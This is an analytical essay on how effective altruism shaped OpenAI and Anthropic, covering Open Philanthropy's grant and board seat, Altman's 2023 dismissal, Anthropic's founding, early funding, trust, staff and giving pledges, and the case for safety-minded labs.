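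The defender pointed to the original pledges, which were worth much less than they sounded. Musk's open-ended guarantee had brought in only $38 million, and he left the board in 2018. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman testified that Musk had lost faith that OpenAI would ever succeed. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, much of its money arrived while Musk, OpenAI's biggest early donor, was withdrawing. Its $30 million was nearly four-fifths of what he gave.

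Ten million dollars a year was also a useful amount for a small lab. It would have paid about 36 researchers at $275,000 each, the founding team's salary after its first raise. In September 2016, Microsoft wanted $10 million in cash for $60 million worth of compute.

On the other hand, OpenAI's leaders soon had much larger sums in mind. OpenAI has since written that in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit structure, though they were open to staying a nonprofit if it could raise enough. Their negotiations with Musk over a for-profit failed that September, six months after the grant, so the $30 million had not solved the funding problem. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times the whole grant.

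The grant probably paid for some research that OpenAI would otherwise have postponed, or let it delay a harder search for money. Given its founders, OpenAI could probably have raised a similar amount elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms. A speed-up of some months is therefore plausible. A speed-up of years would require that no other donor or investor would have stepped in, and there is little sign of that.

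If this defence of the grant is right and OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, Open Philanthropy could not get much by threatening to withdraw it. Its influence depended on Karnofsky's vote and on whether OpenAI's leaders chose to listen to him.

### Karnofsky's defence, and the search for results

Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He added that the grant was a separate matter from the lab's record, because much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions. He did not agree that it had done net harm.

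His comparison with another company works only if that company would have appeared at about the same time. If it would have appeared several years later, the benefit of a somewhat more careful OpenAI has to be weighed against the years of delay that were lost.

In the same interview, Karnofsky described his job as finding ten things to try and letting nine fail embarrassingly, in case the tenth succeeded enough to make up for them. That is a good rule when a failed grant only wastes money. But a grant to a frontier lab can also make the world more dangerous, so the potential harm is far greater than the loss of $30 million. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy worked hard to understand the downsides of its big decisions, but that no philanthropist could avoid unintended effects.

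His defence therefore depends heavily on what the partnership achieved, and there is little public evidence of that. The commenter who had consulted him wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. Another user recalled that someone with inside knowledge had mentioned positive changes but couldn't describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. Boards usually work in private, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that Karnofsky achieved nothing, but outsiders can't assess benefits that remain secret.

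One forum user thought the grant had proved worthwhile when OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of its compute to alignment over four years. Another replied that the promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the compute used in training kept growing about 4.2-fold a year, that fifth would be less than 0.1 per cent of training compute in 2027. Karnofsky had left the board two years before the promise. In 2024 OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Piedmont Exedra reported the breakup, citing testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee.

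Open Philanthropy had set a test for renewing the grant after three years, which was whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing risk or the partnership was tangibly helping it become one. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* later criticised the partnership on the premise that OpenAI was not putting safety ahead of capabilities, though Fowler said he had no knowledge of Open Philanthropy's internal workings. If that premise is right, OpenAI would fail the first part of the test even if the grant had not sped up AI.

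### From Karnofsky to Helen Toner

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their relationship in 2017. His departure ended Open Philanthropy's direct presence on the board.

Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank, joined the board the same year. She had once worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the think tank, and some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. But he described the seat that came with the grant as lasting "a few years", so she did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in November 2018, while Karnofsky was still a director.

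By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He testified that removing Altman had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman.

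Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted Altman out. If Toner's seat had been empty, the other three would still have been a majority of the remaining five members. Her seat was decisive only if an ally of Altman would otherwise have held it, because the board would then have split three against three.

Altman had already tried to remove Toner. She said that he lied to other directors in the attempt, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. The writer Gwern argued, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that expelling her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and keep control permanently. Altman would have had that majority if Sutskever sided with him, since they and Brockman would have outvoted McCauley and D'Angelo three to two. Sutskever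 testified that he supported removing Toner at one point. The outcome depended at least as much on Sutskever's change of mind as on anything Open Philanthropy had arranged.

### The directors' reasons

In 2023 the board publicly complained that Altman was not "consistently candid" with it (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*). Toner gave details in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that he had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. Gizmodo reported her saying that Altman could explain away any single incident, but that after years of this all four directors had stopped believing him. She rejected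 the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened them.

The former directors gave much the same reasons at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Toner told the jury by video that she was used to the board not being informed about things, Daily Journal reported. McCauley, also by video, described complaints from senior executives, lies and resistance to oversight. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

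Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had no vote on the board but made a similar complaint. She testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest.

These accounts are not fully independent. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, and testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He hadn't checked several of its stories with the people involved. The former directors also had their own decision to defend. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used their testimony to attack Altman's credibility. The case was decided on timing, so the court made no finding about whether Altman had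 misled the board. Still, the directors have given the same reasons since 2023, and a senior executive outside the board supported part of their account.

### Was it an effective altruist coup?

In November 2023, Semafor reported that three of OpenAI's six directors had deep ties to effective altruism and that the movement had played a role in the "meltdown". The ties varied in strength. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions, and Toner had worked for several effective altruist organisations. D'Angelo's link was mostly through business. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

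The directors' affiliations are not evidence of why they dismissed Altman. Any board that believes its chief executive is lying to it has a reason to dismiss him, whatever its members think about AI. Sutskever, who told the outside directors that Altman should go, was a co-founder of OpenAI, and no EA organisation had put him on the board.

Events in the days after the dismissal support the story better. According to Sutskever, OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Most company directors would never say that, but it makes sense for someone who believes the organisation exists to protect humanity rather than its investors.

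Sutskever also testified that the directors talked that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He remembered Toner as the director who most supported the idea. He did not know which side approached the other first, and he said the talks were extremely brief because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This account comes from one man, who opposed the merger, and it doesn't show that anyone had planned the merger before the dismissal.

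Distrust of Altman seems to explain why the directors fired him better than their fears about AI do. Those fears may explain why some directors were willing to risk the company afterwards, and may also have made a lack of candour look more serious. McCauley said that the board's doubts about its oversight had grown just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

### What could the board control?

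Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They had the legal power to do so, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. The dismissal failed because the employees who wanted him back threatened to leave for a new team he would run at Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and could offer them jobs.

The board also depended on Altman for information. In 2015 he had proposed a bylaw that would have let the board veto dangerous releases, but if Toner is right, the directors learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter. OpenAI's managers may not have considered ChatGPT dangerous enough for such a rule. But the directors could not delay a release they didn't know about, so their board seats gave them no chance to slow AI down on this occasion. That matters more to the question of acceleration than Altman's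 dismissal, which lasted only days.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that a board should not accept unreliable information from that person. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was true. If he was right, the directors were doing their job when they acted, even though they lost.

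Jaan Tallinn, who had put millions into EA-linked nonprofits and AI startups, told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary EA-motivated governance was, and that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended". Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. An early report suggested that the directors had not consulted lawyers or communications specialists before they acted.

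A better-prepared board might have explained itself to the staff and kept some of them. It would still have faced employees with money at stake and a rich company ready to hire them. We can't tell from one failure how much was due to the design and how much to the execution. But anyone who counts on a board seat to restrain a lab now has to explain how the directors would survive a staff revolt.

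Campbell testified that she worried the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked the same kind of safety experience. A nonprofit board still controls OpenAI, but Olson writes that its new members put more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors, and she sees little chance of another dismissal.

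## How far was Anthropic founded, funded and staffed by effective altruists?

Seven people left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, led the group. The others were his sister Daniela; Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work; and the researchers Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Sam McCandlish. Sam Altman had lost the trust of some of his senior colleagues by then, almost three years before OpenAI's board voted against him.

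Anthropic had much clearer early ties to effective altruism than OpenAI did. The term does not appear in OpenAI's founding emails, whereas three of Anthropic's seven founders had signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, one of the movement's oldest organisations. But people who belong to a movement don't necessarily start a company on its behalf, so the founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI also matter.

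### Why they left OpenAI

Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for a book about AGI, described the departure in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese summary of his article, the seven announced at a company-wide video meeting that they were leaving. Clark had just typed that he loved everyone when their screens went black. OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, cut off their email and locked their laptops.

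In a secret Slack group, Anthropic's founders had discussed which researchers to take from OpenAI, where to find money and how many GPUs they would need, so they evidently meant to train large models from the start. They called their negotiations with OpenAI "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees could follow, how long each side would have to wait before recruiting from the other, and whether those leaving could take internal research with them.

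Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group left OpenAI mainly because it felt the company's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a role.

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and Altman's biographer, gives the personal conflicts more weight. In her report, which Mint ran in India as *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, she accepts that the founders left over safety but also describes "personal wounds that have never healed" and disputes over power and credit. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, describes a long struggle between Amodei and Greg Brockman, in which Amodei tried to minimize Brockman's influence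 over the language models. Amodei also felt denied recognition and access, for example when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. But the summary says that Hagey also found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation.

Roose's account mostly supports distrust as the explanation. According to 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei thought Altman was a two-faced manipulator and Brockman was reckless and hungry for power. Amodei began to record times when he believed Altman had misled him. During the private test of GPT-3, for example, he asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and later claimed he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

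Another dispute concerned Microsoft's $1 billion investment. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. The most likely way to keep that promise was for the other project to acquire OpenAI, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no veto over an acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. This is some of the better evidence that Amodei's concern for safety was sincere, because someone who cared only about status would be unlikely to fight for a clause that might require his own lab to give way to a rival.

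Roose traces the rift to 2017, when Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. In his account, Brockman and Sutskever devised a "Countries Plan", under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it to them and use the money for development.

Hagey dates the first tensions to 2016. In her account, as reported in VnExpress' *Cuộc đấu nội bộ ở OpenAI tạo nên Anthropic thế nào*, the idea of selling AGI grew out of a presentation by an ethics adviser whom Amodei himself had hired. The adviser suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and governments, and Brockman saw this as a way to raise money. When Amodei asked which governments he meant, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia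 and China would be close to treason, and he considered resigning. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

Both sides now have reasons to prefer one version of the split. Anthropic presents itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, as Hagey reports, so a departure over principle is good for its brand. OpenAI looks better if the seven left because of hurt pride. Documents from the time are therefore more valuable than recollections. In December 2017, three years before he had a competing company to promote, Amodei wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the Countries Plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The email shows that he did not invent the concern to justify leaving, though it doesn't show that safety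 was his only motive in 2020.

None of these reasons is specific to effective altruism. Many people outside the movement would also object to an auction of AGI or to a chief executive they thought dishonest. The split looks a lot like the founding of OpenAI, when Musk feared AI and also distrusted the people ahead of him in developing it. In both cases, people who feared the technology started a new lab only after a quarrel about who should control it.

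### The founders

Amodei was interested in effective charity before he worked on AI. Kaplan recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they shared a car to a fellowship event and talked about investigating which charitable causes could do the most good, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. "We had so much largesse to, sort of, disperse," he joked in 2025.

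In 2010 Dario Amodei became the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that he publicly described giving $10,000 to VillageReach, a charity that improves access to vaccines. He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Brown and Clark are the other two founders on the pledge list. The reports do not name Daniela Amodei as a signatory, but her husband, Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell.

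These ties are real, but the pledge is weaker evidence than it first appears. When Amodei signed it, signatories promised to fight poverty in developing countries, and the organisation didn't widen the wording to cover other causes until 2014. His signature shows that he took giving seriously as a student, but not that he joined a movement concerned with AI, which hardly existed in 2010.

His work as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy is more relevant, because it connects him to the part of the movement that made decisions about AI. It also complicates the claim that effective altruists persuaded him that AI was dangerous, since by 2017 he was one of the experts whose views they relied on.

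The founders' most valuable asset was their experience building GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Very few people had comparable experience in 2021, and no effective altruist organisation could have given it to them. But a group with the same experience and no interest in safety might have founded a quite different company, or stayed at OpenAI.

### The early money

Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round (the announcement is listed in Gwern's *‘Anthropic’ directory*). According to the EA Crux Project, a website about AI safety and its funders, Jaan Tallinn led the round, which valued the company at $550 million before the new money. Dustin Moskovitz invested in this round and an earlier seed round. If all $124 million came in at that valuation, the investors received about 18 per cent of the company ($124 million of $674 million).

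The money came from the AI safety community more than from effective altruism alone. Moskovitz is easy to connect to effective altruism, but Tallinn is harder to place because he came to AI risk through the rationalists and had backed DeepMind before effective altruism took much interest in the subject. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, also lists an investment by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. His investment suggests that the founders could have raised at least some money outside these circles.

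In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested about $500 million in Anthropic, four times the total raised in the company's first round. Bankman-Fried was number 1,888 on the pledge list, and said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away.

Whether FTX's investment counts as effective altruist money depends partly on the definition. FTX bought shares in Anthropic rather than giving it a grant. If an investor's plan to donate his profits were enough to make an investment effective altruist, a stake in a soft drinks company could count too. But Bankman-Fried belonged to a movement that ranked AI among its main causes, and he put half a billion dollars into a lab whose founders said they had left OpenAI over safety, so his beliefs seem relevant.

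FTX collapsed that November. Its bankruptcy managers halted a sale of the stake in June 2023, then sold it in two parts in 2024 for about $1.3 billion in total. The stake had been the largest early investment with a link to effective altruism. In 2025, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their own holding to a nonprofit they have not named. According to WFTV, a spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they wanted to avoid profiting personally.

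Measured by the amount invested, effective altruists have not been Anthropic's main funders for years. Amazon alone had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024. Anthropic's first funding round and FTX's investment together came to $624 million, less than 8 per cent of Amazon's total.

Early money mattered more than its share of the total suggests, however. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic had no chatbot on sale, and most investors had not yet seen how ChatGPT would change the market. Anthropic still needed enough money to survive until Amazon invested. The founders could probably have replaced the $124 million, given their record and Schmidt's interest. FTX's $500 million would have been much harder to replace before ChatGPT, and without it Anthropic would presumably have had to train smaller models or go to large technology companies sooner.

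### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has given formal power to people with ties to effective altruism. The trust is a small body whose members have no financial stake in the company. It can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed it to eventually choose a majority. The aim is to have directors who answer to someone other than shareholders.

In 2025 Anthropic's trustees included Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, was one of the first trustees. These trustees had closer ties to organised effective altruism than most of OpenAI's directors did in 2023, when the press was calling Altman's dismissal an effective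 altruist coup.

But the trustees are further from the company's decisions than OpenAI's directors were, because they choose the directors who oversee the chief executive. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman themselves, and they still lost to a staff revolt and a rich investor. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty and would also have to act through the directors.

Critics within effective altruism complain that the trust is opaque and open to influence from investors, and that at least one of the directors it appointed has no visible interest in catastrophic risk. If they are right, the trust does not give effective altruists control of Anthropic. A trust acting for the movement would probably have filled its first board seats with effective altruists. The trustees' backgrounds show whom Anthropic was willing to give the power to appoint directors, but not how they used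 it.

### The staff

In November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* counted the people connected to Anthropic who had signed the 10 per cent pledge. Madata, a Greek news site, reports that the newspaper found at least 50 among current and former employees, investors and senior executives. Infobae and Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) give the same number but mention only current and former employees. The difference matters little, since no version puts the number much above 50.

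Even if all 50 signatories still worked at Anthropic, they would make up less than 1 per cent of its roughly 5,300 employees. But only about 11,500 people worldwide have signed, or roughly one in 700,000, so signatories are thousands of times as common at Anthropic as in the general population. A comparison with other AI labs would be fairer, but the reports don't include one.

The pledge is also a crude way to count effective altruists, because many never sign it and some who signed as students have presumably drifted away from the movement. It is more useful for showing where in the company effective altruists work. Three of the seven founders (43 per cent) signed it, compared with less than 1 per cent of all staff. Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff, Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, also signed. Signatories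 seem to work mostly on safety and policy, but Brown, who is responsible for the company's computing infrastructure, is an important exception.

The proportion of effective altruists on staff was certainly higher at the beginning. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community and that many came from effective altruism. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. People who feared AI could work on it there among others who felt the same, which must have helped the company recruit, much as a sense of mission had helped OpenAI in 2015.

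Anthropic kept recruiting from the movement's institutions after it had grown. Karnofsky joined in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and came to lead the team that examined its main beliefs about AI. He recalled a summary of the hypotheses they were testing: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Later in 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

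Carlsmith's team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that someone who distrusted Open Philanthropy's staff could follow it and say where it went wrong. That is a good standard for a funder whose decisions outsiders find hard to judge. It is also harder to meet when people who assess the danger from AI companies later join one. Carlsmith's move does not show that his earlier work was biased, and his research on AI catastrophe did little to promote the industry. But the same small group of people has advised funders, invested in labs and worked in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

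Staff may also matter more than money. In the comments on Remmelt's post, Ryan Greenblatt argued that people with effective altruist motives had affected OpenAI far more through their work than Open Philanthropy had through its $30 million, though this was a guess and he said he was not confident. The argument is at least as plausible for Anthropic, where such people held senior positions from the start and the early company was small enough for each of them to influence it.

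Anthropic's staff disagree about what the company should do despite their shared background. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the same pledge as Anthropic's chief executive, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

### The promise to give away 80 per cent

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in Anthropic. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the price of the initial public offering (IPO), which implies that they held about $140 billion between them. Three of them also signed the much smaller 10 per cent pledge. Madata reports that *The Economist* valued their promised 10 per cent at about $6 billion.

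According to the company's IPO filing, the 80 per cent pledge is voluntary and revocable, and has no timetable. The founders can also give through private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let a donor commit money now and choose the charities later, so charities may not receive the money for years. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' stock at $99 billion in October, using the latest private price. But a month later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explained that everything in the company's giving programme depended on what the market would pay for its shares.

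The pledge fits effective altruist ideas well, but it does not by itself show that Anthropic is an effective altruist company. Four of the seven founders made it without appearing on the Giving What We Can list. People also gave away great fortunes before the movement existed, as Andrew Carnegie did a century before anyone used the term effective altruism. Dario Amodei has offered a different reason for concern about such fortunes. Fortune (2026) reported that he warned in a January 2026 letter of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

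Anthropic's other giving is more conventional, or at least leaves the company more control. It has set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a charitable foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns, though Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares at up to three to one, and about half of the staff take part.

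These promises have reversed the flow of money between the company and the movement. In 2021 donors who cared about AI safety paid for Anthropic's first computers. Now organisations that those donors support are preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and the founders' pledge alone is worth about 14 times that. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more money for such work in future.

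This creates a conflict of interest for the movement. An organisation that hopes to be given Anthropic shares benefits when they rise, and a slowdown in AI development could make them fall. This won't necessarily make its staff less critical of the company. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a charity with ties to the movement, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The collapse of FTX had given them good reason to learn this. Still, the movement's judgements about whether Anthropic does more good than harm will deserve more suspicion once Anthropic's employees fund much of the movement's work.

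### Why the founders reject the label

Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told an interviewer in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the siblings have distanced themselves from the movement despite their very public ties to it.

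The denials are hard to test because effective altruism has no formal membership. Someone can give away a tenth of his income, advise the movement's largest funder, and still not think of himself as a member. Daniela Amodei's denial is more surprising, since she is married to one of the movement's founders, but her husband's career doesn't show what she believes. Neither sibling's denial contradicts anything in the record, though both make the ties sound weaker than they are.

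Both also had reasons to want distance from effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's fraud had made the movement embarrassing to anyone who had taken his money. It then became a political liability under the second Trump administration. The Standard reported that many of the administration's officials believe effective altruism fuels exaggerated fears about AI, and Amodei is well known for warning about AI. If officials think he belongs to the movement, they can dismiss his warnings as ideology or treat his support for regulation as part of an organised campaign.

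Anthropic's association with effective altruism became a concrete liability in early 2026, when the company and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use AI. The Pentagon barred Anthropic from doing business with it, and Anthropic sued. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism to impose its will on the armed forces. Any company could have had this dispute over what a supplier may forbid its customer to do, but the association let Hegseth present Anthropic's contract terms as the demands of a sect.

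Politicians who use the label this way also tend to lump together people who disagree with each other. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views in September, and Amodei published his essay in favour of a slowdown days later. Politicians in Washington could see the two as parts of one campaign, but Coxon had left because he thought Anthropic was reckless. By the time of the IPO, some prominent safety advocates had broken with Anthropic altogether, even though its association with their community was hurting it politically.

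### How strong is the link?

Anthropic's link to effective altruism is strongest in its founding and staffing. Several founders had held the movement's ideas about giving since they were students, though none was acting for an effective altruist organisation. The early staff came largely from the AI safety community. *The Economist*'s claim that effective altruists helped to start a lab is much closer to the truth for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Torres's phrase "basically an EA organization" might have been a fair exaggeration in 2021, but it does not fit a company with 5,300 employees and public shareholders.

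Funding from effective altruists was important to Anthropic for about two years, but corporate money has since far exceeded it. Trustees with close ties to effective altruism also received the power to appoint directors, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much that power restrains the company.

Influence is the hardest of the four to judge, because it went in both directions. Karnofsky and Amodei were arguing with Brockman about AI in early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, and they already agreed with each other on how much to tell the public. Both thought it unwise to spread optimistic forecasts widely, and Amodei preferred to inform the government first on sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Asking which of them got his views from the other would be artificial. Some of their shared outlook has lasted, as Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could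 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Without effective altruism, the seven founders would still have had their quarrel with Altman and their experience with GPT-3. That would probably have been enough to start some company, since investors outside the movement were already interested. But the company would have had a harder time hiring people who were afraid of the technology, and in 2022 it would have needed another investor willing to risk half a billion dollars on a lab with nothing to sell.

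## Why did people who feared AI think they should build it?

Dario Amodei joined the field in 2014 hoping that AI would speed up medical research, but soon came to think that it would also bring serious risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that this left him with "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

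Anyone who believes this has a reason to want careful people building AI, but it doesn't follow that they should start another company. The labs' founders and supporters gave five arguments for starting one. They often failed to distinguish these arguments, although they rest on different premises and some are much better than others.

### AI is coming anyway

The oldest argument is the one Altman emailed to Musk in 2015, that since nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first. Anthropic gives a similar argument for what it calls its "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by the Hacker News user kouteiheika. It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people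 of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

The argument for building AI holds only if AI of similar power would arrive at about the same time even if careful people stayed out, and if the outcome depends a good deal on who builds it.

Believing the first premise helps make it true. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but has to prepare for the outcomes it expects rather than the ones it hopes for. But a company that trains frontier models helps set the pace it is preparing for. Amodei's case also assumes "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". There were many in 2026 but far fewer in 2015, and people who accepted this argument had founded several of the newcomers.

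Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, doubts that economic forces make technologies inevitable. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some useful inventions are delayed even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939.

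Defenders of the labs can reply that most of these technologies stalled because a regulator or a widespread taboo held everyone back at once. An engineer who declined to work on AI in 2015 couldn't count on a taboo to stop others, as a biologist who declines to clone a human being can. The reply is fair, but it justifies taking a job at an existing lab better than starting a new one. Saying that AI would be built "anyway" also leaves open when it would be built, which matters here as much as it did in Karnofsky's defence of the OpenAI grant.

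### Keep the friendliest labs ahead

In his 2022 essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered why the AI safety community didn't fight the labs. He compared the community's position to a world where Greenpeace and Exxon go to the same parties. He concluded that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead would then pass, he argued, to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce.

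Alexander asked whether we would prefer that OpenAI get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished safety methods researchers had by then, even if that took extra time and money, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates. If the real ones were 2030 and 2060, he wrote, researchers might use the extra thirty years to develop safety methods so good that even sceptics would use them.

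A safety-minded lab in the lead is more valuable if it is far enough ahead to pause. Demis Hassabis has said that as superintelligence comes closer, it might be best to pause improvements and analyse the systems in minute detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. He had raised the idea with one of them, Terence Tao. For this plan to work, a lab has to gain a clear lead over its rivals, recognise when the dangerous stage has begun, and then stop.

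The plan also explains why someone who fears AI might oppose slowing down early. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to have the problems that mattered. He wrote that studying them to learn about those problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a year of delay is much more useful late than early, and a lab that can delay only for a limited time should wait until then to do it. Grace considers this plausible but knows of no analysis that settles it.

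But a lead tends to shrink once others see that it pays. A lab needs money to stay ahead, and to get it the lab has to show investors or customers impressive results. Rivals can see from those results where to invest. Staff can also leave and take what they know with them, as Anthropic's founders did. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected five other actors to become able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability. On that estimate, even a leader that recognised the danger immediately would have less than two years to work on safety.

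A lab can protect its lead by withholding its research and models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on capabilities, so as not to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began to deploy it once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Delaying the release was real restraint, but it ended because of other companies' progress, which Anthropic could not control.

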